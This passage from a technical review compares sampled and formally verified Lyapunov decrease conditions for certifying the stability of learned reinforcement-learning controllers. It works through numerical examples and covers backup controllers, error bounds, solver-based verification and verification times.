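- the critic must fall by a required amount from the present state to the predicted one;
- the critic must lie between two functions that grow with distance from the target.

The method always has at least one solution, because the action of the stabilising policy that comes with V satisfies all four constraints when combined with weights that make the critic equal to V. The stabilising policy never has to control the system itself.

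This argument works only if the sampling time δ, the time for which the controller holds each input constant, is short enough. The required fall in the critic is proportional to δ, while the prediction error can grow with δ². If the fall is δ and the error is 20δ², then at δ = 0.1 the fall is 0.1 and the error is 0.2, so the critic could rise even though its predicted value falls. At δ = 0.01, the fall is 0.01 and the error is 0.002. Under the theorem, for any ball of starting states and any smaller ball around the target, the controller brings the system into the smaller ball and keeps it there if the sampling time is short enough.

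In a simulation with three coordinates, the method's cost was 20 to 40 per cent lower than the known policy's from most starting states on a grid. In the plotted run, it used less control effort but took longer to converge. Osinenko and colleagues set δ to 0.01 without calculating the limit their theorem places on it. The 2024 version doesn't need V or a model, but π₀ must be available to take over.

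### What happens without a backup

A method with no backup controller has to show that its constraints can always be met. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026) studies this case for systems with a known model. The critic's weights change as the system moves, which can offset a rise in the critic's value that the motion alone would cause. The stability theorem holds only if there is always an allowed weight change that produces the required decrease.

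Osinenko gives an example where this fails. The system is dx/dt = x + u, the critic is θx² with θ between 0.1 and 1, and the controller is u = −2θx. At θ = 0.75 the controller is stabilising and the critic falls. At θ = 0.1 the motion of the state makes the critic rise at a rate of 0.16x², and only lowering θ could offset the rise. θ is already at its minimum, so no allowed update can make the critic fall, even though the allowed range includes θ = 0.75.

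Osinenko then tested the method on a simulated cart-pole. It brought the system to the target from all 600 random starting states and passed every numerical check of the decrease condition. A variant that held each input for 4 milliseconds instead of 2 had passed all 20 development trials. In the next test, one run of that variant broke the decrease condition, and a continuous-time run reached a point where no allowed change in the weights worked. The region Osinenko could certify for the successful version extends only about 0.00000003 units from the target, and the paper does not claim that it describes the practical region of attraction.

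Adding a fixed correction to every learned action can't replace a backup controller, because the correction itself can keep the system from reaching zero. Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021), in *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, found an error in the stability proof of one such scheme and gave a counterexample. One case of the counterexample uses the system dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + u, for which the learned controller u = −x₂ is already optimal. The scheme subtracts K‖x‖²/(1 + ‖x‖²) from u. With K = 4, this creates a new rest point at x₁ ≈ −0.27 and x₂ = 0, so a system that starts there never reaches zero, although the learned controller alone would have brought it to zero.

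### A bound on the error of the estimated decrease

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, prove what an estimated decrease can establish when its error has a known bound. They aim to stabilise the distribution of a random system's state. Under x′ = 0.8x + w, the earlier example with random pushes, each step multiplies the mean by 0.8 and changes the variance from v to 0.64v + 0.01. The pair ω = (mean, standard deviation) therefore evolves deterministically and converges to about (0, 0.167). Considering the distribution gives a useful notion of stability for this system, which the 2020 theorem of Han and colleagues excludes.

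The theorem takes a policy and a function W from any learning method, and Shen and colleagues mention LAC's kind of training as one possible source. Let D(ω) be the true change in W over one step, D̂(ω) its estimate, and r the distance of ω from the target. On a closed and bounded region, the theorem requires that

- W lies between two increasing functions of r that are zero at the target;
- D̂(ω) ≤ −σ(r) at every ω, where σ is also increasing and zero at the target;
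- D̂(ω) differs from D(ω) by at most E₁ at every ω;
- giving the policy an estimate of ω instead of its true value changes W at the next step by at most E₂;
- the next ω stays in the region, from every ω in it and for every estimate within a stated error.

The estimates of ω must also stay in the region and within that error at all times. The error limits may depend on random data, in which case they need to hold together with at least a stated probability. Whenever they hold,

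W(ω′) − W(ω) ≤ −σ(r) + E₁ + E₂.

Suppose the estimated decrease in W at some ω is 0.10. If the two errors add up to at most 0.04, W must fall by at least 0.06. If they can add up to 0.12, W could rise by as much as 0.02.

Near the target, σ approaches zero, so a constant error bound always exceeds it there. With σ(r) = 0.1r² and a total error of 0.04, W is guaranteed to decrease only where r is above about 0.63. Shen and colleagues call the rest of the region the residual set. Their theorem establishes convergence to the target only if the errors are zero or shrink fast enough near the target that W still decreases there.

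The bound on the error of D̂ has to hold over the whole region because the system may visit any part of it. The earlier trap between 0.50 and 0.51 is an example, with ω as simply the state because the system has no randomness. If every sample misses the trap, a smooth estimate of the change in W = x² would be −0.36x² everywhere. It would be exact at every sample, and its mean error between 0 and 1 would be only about 0.0009. But inside the trap it would predict a fall of about 0.09 where the true change is zero, so the bound has to cover the largest error, not just the mean.

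The condition that ω stays in the region is also essential, since the bounds do not apply outside it.

### Why the policy must stay fixed

The theorem covers one policy and one W, both fixed before deployment. Changing the policy changes the next state, so an error bound for the old policy may not apply to the new one. Changing W can cancel an earlier decrease. If W falls by 0.06 during a step and an update then raises its value at the new state by 0.10, the net change is +0.04. Repeated updates could keep W from falling even though every step passed the test.

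The 2020 method deals with this by limiting how much new weights can raise the critic's value at the current state. CALF compares each new critic value with the last accepted one and passes control to π₀ when the test fails. Shen and colleagues use neither mechanism and say that stability during policy updates and exploration needs further analysis.

### Where the added knowledge comes from

For a two-wheeled robot, a textbook controller can serve as π₀. Osinenko and colleagues suggest standard designs such as PID control, which corrects the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. But showing that the design works from every starting state usually takes a model. For many systems, the best available controller works only in a limited region. If it works only for |x| < 2, and a learned action moves the state from 1.9 to 2.5, switching to the backup may not bring the state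 back. The 2024 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that π₀ works everywhere.

A backup can also take a long time to bring the system to its goal, because a learned action may undo the backup's progress. Osinenko and colleagues show that the total time is at most roughly the number of successful updates times the longest time that π₀ needs. With 20 updates and 50 steps for π₀, the limit is about 1,000 steps. Reducing ν from 0.1 to 0.001 gives learning more freedom but raises the limit to about 100,000 steps.

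An error bound works without a backup controller but is hard to obtain. Osinenko and colleagues point out in a 2021 note that nobody can know in advance how closely a chosen network will approximate the optimal policy. A bound on the error of D̂ can instead come from a model or from limits on how fast D and D̂ vary between states. The second approach requires the number of samples described earlier.

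Shen and colleagues work out their bounds for a system with one random coordinate, whose distribution is described by a mean and a standard deviation. The learner uses 160 episodes of five steps, with 20,000 samples per step, or about 16 million samples. Wherever the estimated decrease is too small, they replace it with the required value −σ(r). The decrease condition then holds automatically, but the shortfall becomes part of the error, so the guarantee depends entirely on the error bound.

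They compute that error with the true model at 11,822 points. To allow for differences between training runs, they take the largest error from 49 runs as the bound for another run. The resulting residual sets are much larger than the areas where the learned systems settle, and the example does not certify convergence to the target itself.

Using the policy also requires an accurate estimate of the current distribution at every step. Shen and colleagues increase the number of fresh samples over time to keep the total chance of a bad estimate below 5 per cent over an unlimited run. A single robot provides only one state at a time, so in their experiments with a simulated running robot they estimate the distribution from its recent states. They do not compute certificates for those policies, and they propose bounding the errors from data as a next step.

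## Decrease verified at every state of a region

With equations for the system, an engineer can try to prove that L decreases from every state of a region, including states that no sample reached. The proof needs

- a model of the dynamics, or a bound on how far the true next state can be from the predicted one;
- one policy and one function L, both frozen;
- a stated region, usually a box;
- an argument that L falls from every state in the region, usually leaving out a small neighbourhood of the target;
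- a sublevel set of L within the region that the state cannot leave.

Yang and colleagues combine the decrease and the sublevel set in one condition. For a box B, a level ρ and a margin κ, every state x in B must satisfy either

L(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)L(x), with g(x) in B,

or L(x) ≥ ρ. The second alternative exempts states outside the sublevel set, for which the theorem makes no claim. Earlier methods demanded a decrease in the whole box and only then looked for a sublevel set inside it. When Yang and colleagues trained a controller this way for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, they could always find states that broke the demand. With the exemption, they obtained a controller they could verify.

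Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, instead handle jumps out of the checked region by surrounding it with a band wide enough to contain every state the system can jump to in one step. If c is below the lowest value of L in the band, a state with L below c cannot jump there, because the jump would increase L. In the earlier example, the controller sends a state near 1 to 5, where L is only 0.1. The band must include 5, so the certified set can contain only states where L is below 0.1.

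In a small neighbourhood of the target, the fall in L again becomes too small for a numerical check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that a proof excluding this neighbourhood does not establish asymptotic stability. The state might stop short of the target or, in discrete time, even jump back out of the neighbourhood. For continuous time, the tutorial by Li and colleagues leaves out a small sublevel set, L ≤ c₁, instead of a ball. If L falls fast enough wherever it is between c₁ and c₂, and trajectories cannot cross the edge of the box, every trajectory that starts with L ≤ c₂ enters the small set in finite time and stays there.

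A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. The tutorial's discrete-time example uses κ = 0.1 and lets the condition fail by up to 0.000001. Verification then proves that L(x′) ≤ 0.9L(x) + 0.000001, so L eventually falls to about 0.00001 but need not reach zero.

### From grid points to a continuum

As with the trap, a Lipschitz constant allows a check at grid points to cover the states between them. If d(x) = L(g(x)) − L(x) has Lipschitz constant K, then d differs by at most Kτ between two states within τ of each other. L therefore decreases from every state in a region if each state is within τ of a grid point and d is below −Kτ at every grid point.

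For x′ = 0.8x and L = x² between −1 and 1, d(x) is −0.36x² and K is 0.72. If the proof excludes states within 0.1 of zero, the smallest decrease in L among the remaining states is 0.0036, so τ must be below 0.005, which takes about 180 grid points. Excluding only the states within 0.01 of zero takes about 19,800 points. With two coordinates and a uniform grid, the same tenfold reduction in the excluded distance would multiply the number of points by 10,000.

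The number of coordinates matters even more. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10⁴ points for a pendulum with two coordinates and 10²⁴ for a quadrotor with 12. At a billion checks per second, covering the quadrotor's grid would take about 32 million years.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used such a grid in 2017 with a Gaussian process model learned from data. The model predicts the next state and gives an error range for each prediction. They required L to fall for every next state within that range. For instance, if L is 0.70 now and could be as high as 0.63 at the next step, the smallest fall within the range is 0.07, which must exceed Kτ. Their algorithm starts from a policy that is safe near the target and collects data inside the verified region. These data narrow the error ranges, which can allow it to verify a larger region. The guarantee holds with high probability, provided the true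 dynamics are as smooth as the method requires. The researchers tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum.

### Solvers and counterexamples

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) replaced the grid with dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities. The method trains a controller and a candidate V on sampled states, then uses dReal to search for a state, outside a small ball around the target, where V is not positive or does not fall. If no such state exists, the candidate is verified outside the ball. If dReal finds one, that state is added to the training data and training resumes. *Lyapunov Dual-Policy Control*, a bachelor's thesis by Miró López-Feliu that builds on this method, gives the radius of the ball as 0.25.

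dReal works to a chosen numerical precision, which affects its two answers differently. When it reports that no violation exists, that is a proof. A violation that it reports may be a false alarm, at a state that only comes close to breaking the condition.

Training on counterexamples still uses sampled states, but they are chosen because they violate the condition rather than because the policy visited them. Running a full solver search after every round of training is slow. Yang and colleagues instead start from random states and use gradients to move each one towards a larger violation. This search takes little computation but can miss violations, so they run a verifier after training.

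### Bounding whole boxes

A verifier can also test a whole set of states in one calculation. In the earlier example, where x′ = 0.8x and L = x², the change in L is 0.64x² − x². For x between 0.5 and 0.6, 0.64x² is at most 0.2304 and x² is at least 0.25, so the change is at most −0.0196 for every x in the interval.

The same calculation fails for x between 0.5 and 0.7. It gives an upper bound of 0.3136 − 0.25 = +0.0636, although the true change is never above −0.09. The bound is loose because it combines the largest x in one term with the smallest x in the other. Splitting the interval at 0.6 fixes this, since the upper half gives −0.0464. Branch-and-bound repeats the split, dropping the boxes it has verified and dividing the rest.

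For this system, the calculation succeeds whenever the upper end of the interval is less than 1.25 times the lower end. Covering all states whose distance from zero is between 0.01 and 1 takes 42 well-chosen intervals, compared with 19,800 grid points. But no interval that includes zero passes, because the bound there is always positive.

A thousand random samples would probably miss the trap between 0.50 and 0.5002, but this check always detects it. Every interval that overlaps the trap contains a state where L does not change, so a correct upper bound on the change in L over that interval cannot be negative.

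Yang and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a verifier for neural networks. It bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions of the operation's inputs, then combines these into a linear bound on the whole condition. This accounts for the same x appearing in several terms, so the bounds are usually tighter than those from bounding each term separately with an interval. According to the tutorial, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier proves the condition, finds a violation, or runs out of time without a result.

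Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the region into cells, enclose the dynamics between linear bounds, and use mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) to calculate an upper limit on the change in V over each cell. This represents ReLU neurons exactly, because a variable equal to 0 or 1 can indicate whether a neuron outputs zero or its input. Two of their designs for V also have a quadratic lower bound, or quadratic bounds on both sides, at every state and for any weights.

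### Sizes and run times

The run times Yang and colleagues report show how verification takes longer as the number of state coordinates grows. A controller that receives only part of the state needs an observer, a second network that estimates the rest, and the estimation errors become additional coordinates.

| System | Coordinates | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 seconds |
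| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, angle measured | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The networks in these systems are small, with at most 16 neurons per layer. The box for the eight-coordinate system is also small, extending at most 0.63 from the target in any coordinate, while the box for the six-coordinate quadrotor extends to 4 in two of the velocities. Yang and colleagues say the number of coordinates remains an obstacle.

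Later work has improved the methods more clearly than it has raised the number of state coordinates they can handle. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. On the systems they could formally verify, their version of α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. Random sampling is a poor way to locate such a region, which for a cart-pole filled less than 1 per cent of the training box.

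Three papers from 2026 also deal with small systems:

- *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to certify a controller that holds an iron ball in a magnetic field, a system with three coordinates.
- *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that checking the decrease for an industrial type of robot arm took about 5 to 9.5 hours on a graphics processor, and more than 12 hours without one.
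- Ledesma Martin and Pauli, writing in November, test their method on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, both with two coordinates.

A proof also covers only the region that the code checks. Yang and colleagues found an error in the code that Wu and colleagues (2023) had used to verify an aircraft model with six coordinates. The code was meant to skip states where all six coordinates were within 0.1 of zero, but it skipped every state where at least one was, which is about 47 per cent of the box. After Wu and colleagues corrected the error, the code could not complete training on this system.

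### Random systems

If random pushes never stop, a controller cannot hold the state exactly at the target. Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, aim for a target set instead. They look for a non-negative function V and a constant ε > 0 such that

expected value of V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state x outside the target set. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Here the expected value must fall by at least ε, and V cannot go below zero, so the system reaches the target set with probability one. The expected number of steps is at most V(x₀)/ε. Lechner and colleagues assume that the system cannot leave the target set once it is there. They check the inequality with a grid and a Lipschitz bound, which requires the distribution of the noise as well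 as the dynamics.

In the earlier noisy system, x′ = 0.8x + w, the expected change in x² is at most −0.0044 wherever |x| is 0.2 or more. Starting from x = 1, the system therefore takes at most 227 steps on average to get within 0.2 of zero. The true average is far lower, since it takes eight steps without noise. The 2020 average cannot establish this bound because it combines these states with those near the target. The example does not meet the assumption about staying in the target set, since a large value of w can always move the state out again.

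Unlike LSAC's fixed rate μ, a fixed decrease ε is possible here because the condition does not apply near the target.

### A critic that maps the region of attraction

Wang and Fazlyab (2024), in *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a critic and a policy together and then verify the frozen pair. Their critic approximates a value function without discounting,

V(x₀) = ∫ ‖x(t)‖ dt,

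which adds up the distance from the target over all future time. V is infinite if the system never settles. Because a network cannot represent infinite values, Wang and Fazlyab train it on

W(x) = tanh(αV(x)),

which is between 0 and 1 where V is finite and equals 1 where V is infinite. The scale α is a positive constant. W satisfies an equation due to the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov, and the set where W is below 1 is the region of attraction.

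The one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + x³ is an example. It converges to zero from every start between −1 and 1, stays at −1 or 1 if it starts there, and diverges from every start farther out. Inside the region of convergence, V is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of |x|. With α = 1, W is therefore |x|, which reaches 1 at the edge of the region.

The critic's loss compares W with values from simulated trajectories and penalises departures from Zubov's equation at random states. The policy learns to make W fall as fast as possible. Unlike LAC, which is model-free, Wang and Fazlyab's actor-critic method uses the equations of the system to simulate trajectories and to calculate how fast W changes.

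After training, dReal checks three conditions for a level c below 1. Outside a small ball, W must be above its value at the target and must fall at every state where W < c. On the edge of the training box, W must be above c, so that a trajectory cannot leave the box while W falls. A search then looks for the largest c that passes. In the example with W = |x|, passing at c = 0.7 would certify the starts within 0.7 of zero, although all starts within 1 converge.

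On four systems with two coordinates, the verified regions were two to four times as large as those from the methods they compared against. They also verified a region for the chaotic Lorenz system, which has three coordinates, at c = 0.2. The check took so much computation that they did not look for a larger c.

The verification leaves out a ball around the target, which limits what it proves. Miró López-Feliu gives the ball's radius as 0.5, which for a pendulum includes angles of up to 29 degrees from upright. To help with this gap, the thesis proposes a controller that could blend the learned policy with a linear quadratic regulator near the target, where the regulator is provably stable. Miró López-Feliu trains the critic with Zubov's equation and counterexamples from a verifier. Every test run on a simulated pendulum converged, but to complete the proof, the region where the regulator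 is provably stable would have to contain the whole ball.

### Policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, start with a finished policy from PPO, SAC or TD-MPC, a method that plans with a learned model. They take the value function that came with the policy and train a second network to correct it. The candidate is

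V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²,

where J is the learned value function, φ is the correction and β is a small positive constant. This form makes V zero at the target and positive elsewhere.

They also relax the decrease condition. If x₁, …, x_M are the next M states from x, they require

(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x),

where the weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1. Suppose V is 1.0 now and 1.2, 1.1 and 0.5 at the next three steps. With equal weights the mean is 0.93, so the condition holds even though V rises at first. A pendulum that must swing back and forth before it can reach the top needs this kind of freedom.

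Unlike LAC's average over states, this average runs over the future of a single state, and the condition must hold from every state. At least one of the next M values must then be below V(x), and the argument can start again from that state. (The published proof that the state stays close to the target assumes that a fall in V brings the state closer, which is not generally true. Replacing distances with small sublevel sets of V repairs it.)

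The multi-step condition makes a certificate easier to find, but it does not make more systems stable. Long and colleagues show that if all the weights stay above some positive number, a weighted sum of V over the next M states is an ordinary Lyapunov function. In their linear example, x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², the optimal discounted controller stabilises the system for every discount factor above 1/3. A standard one-step test proves this only above 0.81, and their two-step version only above 0.62. However, x² is an ordinary Lyapunov function for this system whenever the controller stabilises it, so the higher thresholds arise because the tests do not use the controller's actual gain.

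Long and colleagues checked the condition for the trained policies at random states outside a ball around the target, with a radius of 0.05 for a pendulum and 0.5 for a cart-pole. With M = 15 for the pendulum and M = 20 for the cart-pole, it held at all 10,000 pendulum states and all 1,000,000 cart-pole states for every policy they tested. They left PPO out of the cart-pole test because it failed from some starting states. If the test states were independent of training, then with 95 per cent confidence the condition fails at less than 0.03 per cent of the pendulum's states outside the ball and less than 0.0003 per cent of the cart-pole's. The abstract says that the method certifies the policies' stability, but these results, though strong, come from samples and are not proofs.

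Long and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying such policies, with their learned weights and certificates, is still computationally challenging. A verifier would have to bound 15 or 20 successive steps of the policy and the dynamics, and any slack in one step's bound widens the next.

Long and colleagues' formal proofs cover different controllers, with two to four layers of eight neurons, which they trained together with V directly on the decrease condition, using a known model. With α,β-CROWN, they verified regions for a pendulum, a path-following vehicle and a six-coordinate planar quadrotor. Increasing M from 1 to 3 raised the certified share of the box from 7 to 16 per cent for the pendulum, from 61 to 66 per cent for the vehicle and from 3.8 to 4.2 per cent for the quadrotor, but verification took longer. The guarantee for the larger regions is also weaker, because a trajectory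 can leave the certified set before it returns. It cannot leave the box, since the check requires all of the next M states to lie inside.

The papers on LAC, POLYC, LSAC and MSACL contain no formal proof for any of their critics, and their learning algorithms do not have the equations that a proof needs. But a pendulum simulator runs on two short equations, which a researcher could give to a verifier after training. The researcher would freeze the networks, replace the random policy with its most probable action, as Long and colleagues do, and rewrite any critic that takes a state and an action as a function of the state alone. Robots that run would be much harder to verify, because they have more coordinates and their feet hit the ground.

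### When the model is wrong

Verification establishes that L decreases under the model, and this carries over to the real system only if the margin of decrease is large enough to cover the model's error. If the real next state is within η of the model's prediction, and L changes by at most S per unit of distance, then the real change in L is at most the verified change plus Sη.

For the model x′ = 0.8x and L = x² between −1 and 1, the slope bound S is 2. With a model error bound of η = 0.01, the real change in L is at most −0.36x² + 0.02, which is negative wherever |x| is above 0.24. The proof still shows that the state gets within 0.24 of zero. If the real system is x′ = 0.8x + 0.01, the state settles at 0.05, so the bound is conservative but correct, whereas a proof without a margin would establish nothing about this system.

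A verifier can include the error from the start. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a theorem for disturbances w of limited size, which requires

L(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)L(x) + ψ(w)

for every allowed w. If ψ(w) is never above v, a sublevel set L < ρ is forward invariant whenever ρ is at least v/κ, provided the next state also stays in the box. For x′ = 0.8x + w with |w| at most 0.1, L = x² satisfies this with κ = 0.2 and ψ(w) = 5w². Then v is 0.05, and the smallest such set is |x| < 0.5. This is the best possible result, because a constant push of 0.1 moves the state towards 0.5 and holds it there.

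The limit on the error must be based on evidence such as measurements or known tolerances of the machine. Transitions recorded on the machine avoid the need for this limit, since they already include the effects of its friction and delays. None of the four methods has used this advantage yet, because all their published tests were in simulation.

### Sampled and verified decrease compared

| | Sampled decrease | Verified decrease |
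|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Transitions from the policy under test; for a statistical bound, random states that played no part in training | A model or a bound on its error, a frozen policy and L, and correct verification code |
| What follows | L fell on the recorded transitions; with random states, violations are rare, but a rare violation can still trap many trajectories | Every trajectory from the certified set stays in it and converges to the target, or to the neighbourhood that the proof left out |
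| If the model differs from the real system | Data from the machine are unaffected; data from a simulator share its errors | The conclusion can fail unless the margin covers the difference |
| With more coordinates | The number of samples needed to bound the share of violations stays the same, but ruling out every trap takes exponentially more | A uniform grid grows exponentially, and so can the number of boxes; Yang and colleagues needed 33 seconds for two coordinates and 8.9 hours for eight |
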